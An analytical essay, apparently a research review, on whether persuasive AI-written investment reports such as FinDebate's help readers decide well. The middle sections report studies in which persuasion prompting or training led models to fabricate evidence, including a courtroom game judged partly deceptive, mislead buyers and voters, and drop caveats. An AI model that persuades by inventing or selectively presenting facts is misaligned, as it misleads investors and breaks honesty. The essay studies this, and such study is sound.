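3. The reader learns nothing from the report except that it is convincing.

The odds therefore stay at 1.5, and the reader should still think the call has a 60% chance of being right. If a writer produces 100 reports, 60 with right calls and 40 with wrong ones, and convinces the reader nine times out of ten in both groups, the reader will find 54 of the right calls and 36 of the wrong ones convincing. Of those 90 reports, 54, or 60%, have the right call.

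Scott Alexander makes the same argument in Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading a book of fringe ancient history that seemed obviously correct, then rebuttals that seemed equally correct, then replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe writers were almost as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another, so some of their arguments had to be wrong. Alexander concludes that if false arguments sound as good as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". An investor could run a similar check by asking a system for both a Long and a Short report on ABM, and would learn little from finding one convincing if the other was convincing too.

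#### The starting estimate

The argument holds for any starting estimate, not just 60%, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. But the reader needs to get that estimate from somewhere other than the report's prose, such as the system's past record. The 75% printed in a FinDebate report would be a poor source, because it comes from the prompt's template.

#### What else the reader learns

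The third premise is usually false, because a report also contains facts. A reader who didn't know that ABM's revenue had grown by 10.7% learns something about the company, however the writer phrases it. Whether this makes the call more likely to be right depends partly on whether the share price already reflects that growth.

Facts that a persuader has selected are still weaker evidence than the same facts from a neutral source. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a company. Each has a 60% chance of being favourable if the Long call is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, independently of the others. If a neutral source picks three at random and all three are favourable, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. That raises the reader's probability that the call is right from 60% to about 84%.

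Suppose a persuader looks through all ten facts and presents three favourable ones whenever there are at least three. The persuader can do this about 99% of the time if the call is right and about 83% of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the reader's confidence in the call should rise from 60% to about 64%. The same three facts could appear in both cases, but here they are weaker evidence because someone looking for three pieces of good news can find them for almost any company.

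A reader who doesn't know that a report's facts were selected to persuade will treat them as a fair sample and end up much too confident, even though every statement is true. This is probably the main way a persuasion instruction could harm investors without causing factual errors.

#### Whether wrong calls can be as convincing

The main objection to the argument is that writers usually have better evidence for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones. If a company's customers are leaving and its debts are growing, even a skilled writer may struggle to make a convincing case for buying its shares. Convincing reports would then be right more often than unconvincing ones, so a reader should give them some weight.

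Suppose that 80% of reports on right calls are convincing, compared with 60% of reports on wrong calls. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a convincing report should raise a reader's confidence that the call is right from 60% to about 67%. If an instruction to persuade raises these figures to 95% and 90%, both kinds of report are convincing more often, but a convincing report should now raise the reader's confidence only to about 61%.

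The instruction to persuade also removes most of the reports that would serve as warnings. An unconvincing report should lower the reader's estimate to about 43% with or without the instruction, but the instruction cuts the number of unconvincing reports from 28 in 100 to seven. These figures are invented. An instruction to persuade could in principle help right calls more than wrong ones, for example by leading the model to find strong evidence it had overlooked. It makes a report's persuasiveness less informative only if it helps weak cases more, which seems likely when strong cases were already convincing.

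The argument also applies less to readers who can judge the evidence. Alexander limits it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields where the reader knows little, and still trusts ordinary reasoning elsewhere. A professional who follows ABM closely would notice the missing lawsuit at once, so the Short opening should convince them less. A beginner is much more like Alexander reading about ancient history.

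### The information in analysts' prose

There is good evidence that the text of investment reports can contain useful information. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, studied about 1.2 million reports that human analysts wrote between 2000 and 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. Lv used a language model to convert each report's content into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the share's return over the next 12 months. The predictions for each month, starting in 2005, used only earlier data.

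A strategy of buying the shares with the best predictions and shorting those with the worst earned an average of 1.04% a month. After Lv allowed for standard explanations of share returns, 0.68% a month remained. The text still helped to predict returns after Lv accounted for the analysts' recommendations, earnings forecasts and target prices. The strategy also worked on reports published after the language model's training data ended, when that data could not have included later share prices.

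These results count against the strongest version of the likelihood-ratio argument. If analysts wrote the same things about good and bad shares, their prose couldn't have predicted returns. But Lv measured whether the content was informative, and informative content may not convince readers. Strategies that sorted reports by the tone of their headlines or body text didn't reliably beat the market. The useful information was in what the analysts wrote about, particularly growth, valuation and investment opportunities. Discussion of these topics made up 15% of the text but accounted for 41% of the strategy's return relative to its risk.

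In an earlier draft, Lv found that the reports' predictive power came mainly from those with a negative tone but a favourable long-term outlook. One analyst called a company's shares "an attractive long-term investment" while warning that an industry downturn could bring more bad earnings news. Some of these reports also downgraded the shares.

An editor who had to make such a report as persuasive as possible without changing its recommendation would be tempted to remove the contradiction. If the recommendation was Short, the favourable outlook would look like a weakness in the argument, so the editor would probably shorten it or make it less prominent. The report would then be clearer and more convincing, but it would contain less of the information that predicted returns.

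The analysts in Lv's study were human and, as far as the study shows, nobody had told them to maximise persuasion. The study also looked at returns over 12 months, while FinDebate's longest call is for one month. So the study is strong evidence that investment prose can be informative, but only indirect evidence about prose that a model has rewritten to persuade.

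## How pressure to persuade affects factual accuracy

A report can mislead readers even when every sentence is true, but an instruction to persuade may also make some sentences false. Cai and colleagues' combined scores can't show whether this happened in FinDebate. No published experiment appears to measure the effect in investment reports, so the evidence has to come from political conversations, simulated trials and sales pitches.

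### Why errors can increase when nobody asks for them

Persuasive writing often relies on specifics, such as figures, dates, named customers and comparisons with competitors. Each of these adds a claim that can be wrong. If 10% of a model's claims are wrong, a report with 10 claims contains one error on average, and a report with 30 contains three.

The error rate may rise as well, because a model can run out of well-supported facts. Suppose a transcript supports ten claims, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It must recall or guess any further claims, and it gets those right 60% of the time. A report with only the ten supported claims contains half an error on average. Adding 15 more claims raises the expected number of errors to 6.5 and lowers accuracy from 95% to 74%.

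The instruction also affects which claims the model selects. A Long report on ABM would be more convincing if it said the company faced no other large lawsuits. If the transcript didn't mention whether there were any, a careful analyst would leave the claim out or say the answer is unknown. A model that picks the most convincing sentence available may well include the claim anyway, because an invented claim can be made to fit the argument without having to match the facts about the company.

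An unsupported claim makes a report less persuasive only if readers notice it. Most readers won't check the finished report against the transcript, and Cai and colleagues don't describe any step in which FinDebate does.

### Prompting and training

Developers can use prompting or training to push a model towards persuasion. A prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters, so the model gets no training signal from whether its text convinced anyone.

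Developers train a model to persuade by measuring how well its texts persuade readers and adjusting its parameters so that it writes more of the kinds that succeed. If invented evidence persuades readers, the model will produce more of it, even if its prompt forbids this and nobody intended it.

Some systems generate several versions of a reply and use a second model, trained on people's reactions, to pick the one most likely to persuade. This leaves the writing model unchanged but still favours the kinds of replies that have persuaded real people.

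FinDebate uses only prompts, so experiments on prompting match it more closely than experiments on training. The training results would matter more if a broker tuned the model that writes its reports on readers' ratings or trades.

### An experiment on political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

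The researchers told every model to persuade, using one of eight prompts chosen at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Other prompts added a technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or describing what other people believe. In the "information" prompt, they told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence.

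The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved participants by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appeals to moral values were less persuasive than the basic prompt, as was "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the participant's views at length.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The mean score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers scored a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated at 0.84 with the model's. That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it's less certain that the checker was as reliable on other models' messages.

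The information prompt made the most persuasive models much less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% | −16 |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 70% | 56% | −14 |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 82% | 72% | −10 |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost less accuracy under the information prompt, but it also gained less persuasive force.

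The March 2025 GPT-4o also made more checkable claims under the information prompt, with more than 25 per conversation compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. At the accuracy rates in the table, roughly nine or more of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with about two under the other prompts. The information prompt had asked for high-quality facts, but this didn't guarantee that the model would supply them.

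Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. A participant would see about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

All eight prompts told the model to persuade, so the study doesn't show how accurate the same models would have been if asked only to inform. It measures the effect of adding an instruction to use a lot of evidence. Persuading with a lot of evidence is still quite close to the combined task of FinDebate's Trust and Leader agents.

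### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The evidence suggests that the false claims were a side effect of making more claims rather than the cause of the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

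The first of these tests is fairly weak, because a 2.5-point increase is small. But if the result holds, a developer could remove the false claims from a persuasive text without making it much less persuasive.

How pressure to persuade affects accuracy probably depends on whether the conclusion being argued for is true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. Most political questions have many true facts on both sides that an honest persuader can use, but far fewer true facts support a conspiracy theory.

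After a mixed quarter, a writer can find true reasons for either a Long or a Short call. But if the evidence is clearly against a call, a writer who isn't allowed to change it will soon run short of true reasons to support it. The pressure to invent evidence is therefore likely to be greatest for the calls that most need changing, and FinDebate's preservation constraint prevents those changes.

### Results from newer models

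Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on newer models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The models argued about the US minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants, and the researchers measured how many more people took the model's side than in a control group.

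The information prompt had no overall advantage. In the second experiment, it raised the effect from 17 to 20 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10 to 14 for Grok 4, but cut it from 20 to 11 for GPT-5. The first experiment included two of the models that Cai and colleagues used for FinDebate, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt made both one or two points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance.

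The 27% gain therefore doesn't seem to hold for language models in general. These results cover persuasion but not the accuracy of the claims, so it is unclear whether newer models still become less accurate when a prompt asks for more evidence, even if they no longer become more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues also had a model score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Participants changed their minds less in conversations where the persuading model acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. This is a correlation, and a model may hedge more when the other person is already resisting. But if investors react similarly, an instruction to maximise persuasion could lead a model to remove caveats that keep a statement accurate, for example by changing "Managers expect margins to recover if wage costs ease" to "margins will recover".

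### Training on what moves an audience

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effects of training. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to select the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When they instead trained the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasion hardly changed.

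The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained either version, so the comparison doesn't show that training for persuasion caused the errors.

Training a model to persuade doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Training a model on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by about 0.3 standard deviations over the same model before that step. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer stronger arguments to weaker ones, produced no measurable further increase.

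### The courtroom game

The clearest evidence that training for persuasion can produce false claims comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a game from criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

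False claims are easier to identify in this setting than in an open debate, where someone has to research each claim. A claim about the evidence counts as fabricated if it introduces a specific fact, such as a witness, an object or a date, that isn't in the prosecutor's material.

The prosecutor's reward is

final belief in guilt − starting belief in guilt + 0.1 × format score.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. The basic prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. But if the juror's belief goes from 10% to 80%, the prosecutor earns 0.7 for the change, whether it used real testimony or made some up. The format score only encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly.

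The training made both models far more persuasive. Qwen3-8B shifted the belief of a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 37 before training. But the models also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game, such as fabricating evidence, distorting real evidence, making threats and misstating the burden of proof. Fabrications became more than four times as frequent overall, and with the sceptical juror they rose from about one per game to more than six.

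In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained Qwen3-4B cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and "a public-house surveillance video", which could not have existed because no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of test games after training against a neutral juror, whose starting belief was 50%, and in nearly all of them after training against the sceptical one. It also fabricated evidence in games in which it persuaded a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet, although it had never trained on either.

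### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model recognises that a claim is unsupported but presents it anyway, and hallucination when the model fails to recognise that the claim is unsupported. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true.

The researchers asked the model in two ways whether its claim was true. In the first, the model saw only the case background, the evidence and the claim. In the second, it resumed its role as prosecutor at the moment before it had made the claim, and the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully. Calling the claim false suggests deception, because the model could recognise the fabrication, while calling it true suggests hallucination.

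Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, probably because they were more blatant. But the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, even when tested on the same claims. They also made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues attribute this last result to the pressure of the role. A model's ability to recognise a fabrication seems to depend on context, and a prompt that commits the model to one side may lead it to judge claims by whether they help that side. A simpler possible explanation is that the prosecutor's version of the test often includes the model's own earlier arguments, and a fabrication may look more plausible next to others like it.

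The test also can't show what happened while the model was writing. A model that identifies a claim as false when asked may not have checked it while writing, so some of what the test counts as deception could be carelessness.

The result still matters for a system like FinDebate, where the last role to edit the report also has the strongest instruction to persuade. If that role also had to check the facts, it might miss errors that the same model would catch under a neutral prompt.

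### Sales pitches and campaign messages

Sales copy resembles a broker's report more than a criminal trial does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions and campaign messages from political candidates' biographies. For each product or candidate, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers or voters chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

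The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |

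The problem grew in all four cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better.

The increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14% relative to the original model, or about three extra pitches in every thousand. El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. In a third task, writing social media posts about news articles, training reduced Llama's rate of disinformation but nearly tripled Qwen's.

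The audiences in these experiments were language models, but the gain in sales seems to carry over to people. When human participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training, they preferred the post-training version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

### From politics, trials and sales to investment reports

A model writing a report on an earnings call can draw on the transcript, whereas the models in the political conversations had to supply their facts largely from memory. Having the transcript should reduce errors, especially in figures that the model can copy. It doesn't prevent them, since the courtroom models were given the evidence and still made things up. The protection is also weaker in FinDebate's last three roles, which don't receive the transcript.

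Readers also can't reply to a report. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to a model, and GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than its messages. A conversation gives a model several chances to add claims in reply to objections, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation is a poor estimate of the number in a report.

The simulated juror was probably easier to convince than a real investor. Wei and colleagues told it that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to suspect a fabrication. Its average certainty of guilt rose from 10% to about 96%.

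*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) sets out the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which implies that a rational audience's final beliefs must average to its starting belief. So either the juror was far too easily convinced, or 10% was the wrong starting belief for these cases. Investors may know that a broker wants them to trade, but many will assume that the figures in a report are real, as the juror did.

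Some of the strategies that Wei and colleagues count as misaligned are normal in an investment report. Their category of "belief coercion" includes telling the audience what probability to hold or what decision to reach. A report that recommends a Long position with 75% conviction does both. Their figures for fabrication therefore apply more directly to investment reports than their finding that misaligned strategies increased by over 25%.

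Honest methods can persuade too. When Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, the strategies most closely linked to a change in the juror's belief included logical appeal as well as distortion and fabrication. The reward didn't depend on which strategy was used. Adding a penalty for misaligned strategies reduced their use but also made persuasion somewhat less effective. A model that starts with good evidence and a sound conclusion may be able to persuade better just by explaining its reasoning more clearly.

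Selective disclosure is another way to persuade without false claims. Cheng and You trained small models to change an audience's beliefs by choosing what to reveal, which they describe as persuasion without deception. If a report-writing model learned the same skill, a fact-checker might find no errors, but the reader would still get the kind of one-sided selection that made the ABM openings misleading.

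FinDebate uses a prompt, a source document, and much larger models than those in the training experiments, all of which suggest fewer fabrications than in the courtroom game. Revenue and earnings are probably the safest part of an investment report, because the model can copy them and readers can look them up. Claims that fill a gap in the transcript, as "silicone" filled a gap in the product description, are riskier. These might concern a company's market share, the strength of its customer relationships, or why a cost won't recur.

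## Persuasiveness ratings compared with correct decisions

The Earnings2Insights contest tested whether reports helped readers invest better, which checking the facts in a report doesn't show. Readers rated how persuasive each report was and made investment decisions, and the organisers compared those decisions with later share prices.

### How the contest worked

Takayanagi and colleagues gave every team the same 64 earnings calls. Forty came with short reference summaries. For the other 24, the organisers had reports by professional analysts but did not share them with the teams. Of the 45 teams that registered, 12 submitted reports, and each of these wrote one report per call.

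The organisers recruited readers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Readers had to be native English speakers in the UK or the US with a good record on earlier tasks, but they didn't need any investment experience. Cai and colleagues describe them as experts, which seems wrong. Each person was paid £8 for an hour's work on 12 reports, which allowed about five minutes to read each report, make the decisions and give the ratings.

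Readers chose Buy, Neutral or Sell for the next day, week and month. A Buy was correct if the share rose over the matching period of one, five or 20 business days, and a Sell was correct if it fell. A team's overall score was its average accuracy across the three periods. Readers also rated each report from 1 to 7 for clarity, logic, persuasiveness, readability and usefulness.

The number of participants is not entirely clear. Takayanagi and colleagues give 192, the number needed for three people to read each of the 768 reports, but they also write that the study required 210. According to Chatwal and colleagues, the organisers excluded 34 of the 210 for failing attention checks. That would leave 176, so some reports probably had fewer than three readers.

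### The results

The table lists the teams by overall accuracy. The last column gives the average rating from GPT-4.1, which the organisers used as a model judge.

| Team | Correct decisions, overall | Correct decisions, one month | Persuasiveness, human readers | Average rating, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKE (FinDebate) | 58.1% | 57.0% | 5.95 | 4.80 |
| DataLovers | 57.9% | 52.9% | 5.32 | 4.13 |
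| Jetsons | 57.1% | 55.2% | 5.81 | 4.83 |
| SigJBS | 54.5% | 51.2% | 5.59 | 4.60 |
| iiserb | 53.7% | 47.7% | 5.14 | 4.81 |
| PassionAI | 53.7% | 46.6% | 4.39 | 4.14 |
| Finturbo | 52.4% | 50.0% | 4.90 | 4.63 |
| Bgreens | 52.2% | 51.6% | 5.51 | 4.58 |
| LangKG | 51.8% | 42.4% | 5.90 | 4.90 |
| SI4Fin | 51.5% | 49.7% | 5.60 | 4.92 |
| KrazyNLP | 47.1% | 37.5% | 5.21 | 4.83 |
| bds-LAB | 46.2% | 47.4% | 5.03 | 4.51 |

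Looking only at FinDebate, which came first for both decisions and persuasiveness, one might conclude that persuasive reports lead to good decisions.

LangKG, the system by Prasanna and Su, came second for persuasiveness, 0.05 points behind FinDebate. It had the highest average across the five ratings, and its 6.13 for usefulness was the highest score any team received for any quality. But its readers' decisions were right only 51.8% of the time, with 58.9% right at one day and 42.4% at one month. LangKG's prompt required a Long or Short call at every horizon, so the model couldn't decline to make a one-month prediction when the evidence was thin.

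PassionAI shows the opposite pattern. Readers found its reports by far the least persuasive, but made slightly better decisions with them than with LangKG's.

Across all 12 teams, the correlation between persuasiveness and overall accuracy is about 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that accuracy rises in a perfect straight line with persuasiveness. The more persuasive systems tended to have more accurate readers, but the relationship was weak.

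With only twelve points, the correlation is imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.76, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest negative relationship to a strong positive one. The correlation also depends heavily on single teams, falling to 0.20 without FinDebate and rising to 0.51 without PassionAI.

Readability was the rating most closely related to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.57. The other four ratings, including persuasiveness, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.46. People may make better decisions when they can follow a report easily, but the highest of five noisy correlations is usually an overestimate. FinDebate's lowest rating was for readability, at 5.17.

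In the Bgreens paper, *From Earnings Calls to Investment Reports*, Satapathy, Liew and colleagues (2025) take the correlation between ratings and accuracy as a sign that clear, logical reports directly improve decisions. The contest results can't support this, because a team with a better language model or better financial data might produce both better investment calls and better prose, even if the prose had no effect on decisions. In some places, the paper also presents FinDebate's results (58.1% and 5.95) as those of Bgreens, which scored 52.2% and 5.51.

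A correlation across teams also doesn't show whether a team's most persuasive reports were the ones with correct decisions. A system could have the same average persuasiveness and accuracy whether it was more convincing when right or equally convincing when wrong. Checking this would require comparing persuasiveness ratings for correct and incorrect decisions from the same system.

### How much 64 earnings calls can show

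Even a system with no skill will sometimes score well by luck. If a system has a true accuracy of p and makes n independent calls, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in its score) is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With p at 0.5 and n at 64, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 64) = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points. FinDebate's 58.1% is 8.1 points above a coin flip, or about 1.3 standard errors. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten.

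FinDebate was also the best of 12 systems. If all 12 had guessed independently, there would have been about a 70% chance of at least one doing that well. The true chance is lower because the systems wrote about the same 64 companies, so their results were partly correlated, but it is still well above 10%.

The 6-point figure may be too high, because each report produced up to nine decisions (three readers at three horizons). If all 576 decisions for a team were independent, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and FinDebate would be almost four standard errors above chance. But they aren't independent, because three people who read the same Long recommendation will often all choose Buy, and then they are all right or all wrong.

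Averaging the three horizons reduces the standard error somewhat, because a share that rises on the first day may still fall over the month. If readers follow the same call at every horizon, and a share's daily moves are independent and of similar size, the standard error is about 4.4 points, which puts FinDebate 1.8 standard errors above chance. The true standard error is probably larger, because the largest move often comes just after the results and counts towards all three horizons. Companies that report in the same weeks also tend to rise and fall with the market, so 64 calls contain less information than 64 independent events.

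The same reasoning applies to LangKG's poor one-month result. Its 42.4% is 1.2 standard errors below chance, about as far below as FinDebate's overall score is above. A reader who did the opposite of LangKG's readers would have been right 57.6% of the time at one month, slightly more often than FinDebate's readers. But results of this size can easily arise by chance, so LangKG isn't a reliable guide to what not to do.

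Some teams draw stronger conclusions than the scores support. Sinha and colleagues, whose SigJBS system came fourth, describe its accuracy as consistently above chance, but at one week and one month it was 51.3% and 51.2%, about a fifth of a standard error above 50%. Yang and Peng (2025), in *Beyond Summaries*, describe Finturbo's 50.4% for the next day as a moderate degree of success, although random guessing would be expected to do almost as well. Satapathy and colleagues suggest that accuracy just under 60% may be a practical ceiling for systems that rely on transcripts, but the standard errors are too large for the best of 12 scores to show where a ceiling is.

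A larger contest could settle some of this. If a system's true accuracy were 58%, a test on about 300 independent calls would have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin flip at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing FinDebate from DataLovers, which finished 0.2 points behind, would take far more calls than any contest with human readers could realistically include.

### What counted as a good decision

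The organisers made several choices about scoring that affect what the 58.1% means.

#### Neutral answers

Takayanagi and colleagues dropped Neutral answers from the calculation, since a reader who is unsure hasn't predicted anything. This is reasonable, but accuracy then depends only on the reports that led readers to a decision. Suppose one system's readers make 100 decisions and get 55 right, while another's choose Neutral 90 times and get seven of the other ten right. The second system scores 70% and the first 55%, although the second led readers to only ten decisions. The organisers don't give the number of Neutral answers for each team, so it is impossible to tell how much this affected the ranking.

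The Neutral option also weakens the contest's reward for persuasion. The official task description had announced only two choices, Long and Short, and required reports to be convincing enough for investors to follow. Under those rules, an unconvinced reader might act against a good recommendation and lower the team's score. With a Neutral option, the same reader can choose Neutral and not be counted in the score.

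If every unconvinced reader chose Neutral, and readers followed right and wrong calls equally often, a team's score would be the share of its calls that were right, however persuasive its reports were. Some unconvinced readers probably did choose the opposite side, so persuasion still mattered, but less than the teams might have expected.

#### The size of gains and losses

A rise of 0.1% counted the same as a rise of 15%. An investor who stakes the same amount on each of ten trades, makes 1% on nine and loses 20% on the tenth has an accuracy of 90% but loses 11% of one stake overall. Small moves also add noise, because whether a share ends the day up or down by 0.1% is close to random. The thresholds that Huang and colleagues set for a rise and a fall reduce this problem.

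#### Conviction levels

The organisers scored only the direction of readers' decisions, not the conviction levels stated in the reports. A wrong call at 75% lowered a team's score no more than a wrong call at 55%, so teams had no reason to state modest probabilities and may have had a reason to avoid them, if confident reports seem more persuasive. FinDebate stated a conviction of about 75% on nearly every call, which therefore could not hurt its ranking.

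#### Buying everything

It also makes sense to compare FinDebate with always choosing Buy or always choosing Sell, as well as with a coin flip. If 56% of the shares rose, always choosing Buy would be right 56% of the time, and FinDebate would lead by only about two points. If only 45% rose, always choosing Sell would be right 55% of the time. The overview doesn't give the percentage of shares that rose or a score for either strategy.

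It's also unclear which returns the organisers used. They refer to realised stock returns, which suggests ordinary price changes. But Sadhu and colleagues, who entered as iiserb, refer to "event-study" returns, which usually exclude the movement of the wider market. With those returns, buying everything would probably score closer to 50%.

The missing comparison matters because language models may tend to recommend buying. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a bullish bias shared by trading signals that language models produced independently. In a rising market, a system with this bias would score well even if it used no information from the earnings call.

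The organisers did not publish decision scores for readers who saw only the transcript or only one of the professional reports. The contest therefore ranks the systems against each other but does not show whether any of them improved readers' decisions.

#### Old earnings calls

The teams' models may also have been trained on some of the answers. ABM's call took place in September 2021, years before most teams' models were released, so their training data could include news about what happened to the company and its shares afterwards. Several teams told their models to use only the information supplied, but a prompt can't guarantee this. Testing on calls that took place after the training data ended would avoid the problem.

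Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk got 55.4% accuracy from simple prompts that asked language models to assess the shares in Spain's main index, without writing a report or trying to persuade readers. They describe the improvement over random guessing as limited. FinDebate's 58.1% is not much higher, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the shares, periods and definitions of success differ.

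### The model judge disagreed

The organisers also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the reports on the same five qualities and to compare them with reports by professional analysts. GPT-4.1's rankings were very different from the ranking based on readers' decisions.

DataLovers is the clearest example of a mismatch between persuasiveness ratings and correct decisions. Its readers ranked second for correct decisions, but the judge gave its reports the lowest average rating and preferred them to the professional reports in only 34.5% of comparisons, excluding ties. The judge preferred KrazyNLP's reports to the professionals' 96.2% of the time, the highest rate in the contest, but its readers were right less than half the time. SI4Fin, by Tan and colleagues, had the highest average rating from the judge and won 95.6% of its comparisons, but its readers ranked tenth for correct decisions.

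Across the 12 teams, the accuracy of readers' decisions correlates at about −0.18 with the judge's average rating and at about −0.29 with the judge's preference for a team's reports over the professionals'. Neither correlation is strong enough to show that the judge favoured bad advice, but there is no sign that higher scores went with better decisions.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that model judges may not reflect how investors behave. They add that amateurs often find professional analysts' reports hard to follow and unconvincing, so a report that resembles a professional's may not help them. That could explain the results for DataLovers, whose human ratings were highest for readability.

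The judge partly agreed with the human readers about quality, with a correlation of about 0.56 between their average ratings. The main difference may therefore be between rating a report, whether a person or a model does it, and making a correct decision with it. Human readers rated LangKG highest overall and the judge rated it second, but it came ninth for correct decisions.

Other research fits this explanation. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), eight experts rated research reports on eight companies, and GPT-5's ratings agreed closely with theirs. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), an earlier experiment with GPT-4, ratings of a text's quality were closely related to readers' decisions, but a report can change a decision without making it correct.

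Luck may also explain part of the disagreement. If DataLovers' true accuracy were 53%, its score of 57.9% would be less than one standard error above that. The reports could then have been weak, as the judge rated them, and the readers lucky in which shares rose. The organisers treat the decisions as the better measure of usefulness, which is sensible in principle, but a surprising result from 64 calls isn't strong evidence against the judge's ratings.

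Model judges also tend to favour texts because of their position in the prompt, their length, or their similarity to the judge's own writing, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026). The paper recommends calibrating judges against human ratings and sending cases of strong disagreement to experts.

Rallabandi and colleagues used a model judge to choose their reports and still came third for decisions. They generated reports with four versions of their Jetsons system, had Claude Sonnet 4 grade them, and submitted the highest-graded report for each call. The readers never saw the lower-graded reports, so we can't tell whether this selection improved the result.

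### Whether readers' decisions are the right test

The winner would have been LangKG on readers' average ratings, SI4Fin on the judge's ratings, and KrazyNLP on comparisons with professional reports. The organisers argue that evaluation should rely mainly on readers' decisions, with automatic scores as a supplement.

Their argument is strong where persuasion is concerned. A convincing report can get a high persuasiveness rating even if it leads readers to lose money, but that harm lowers its decision score. Ratings alone would have made LangKG look like a success and would not have revealed its 42.4% at one month.

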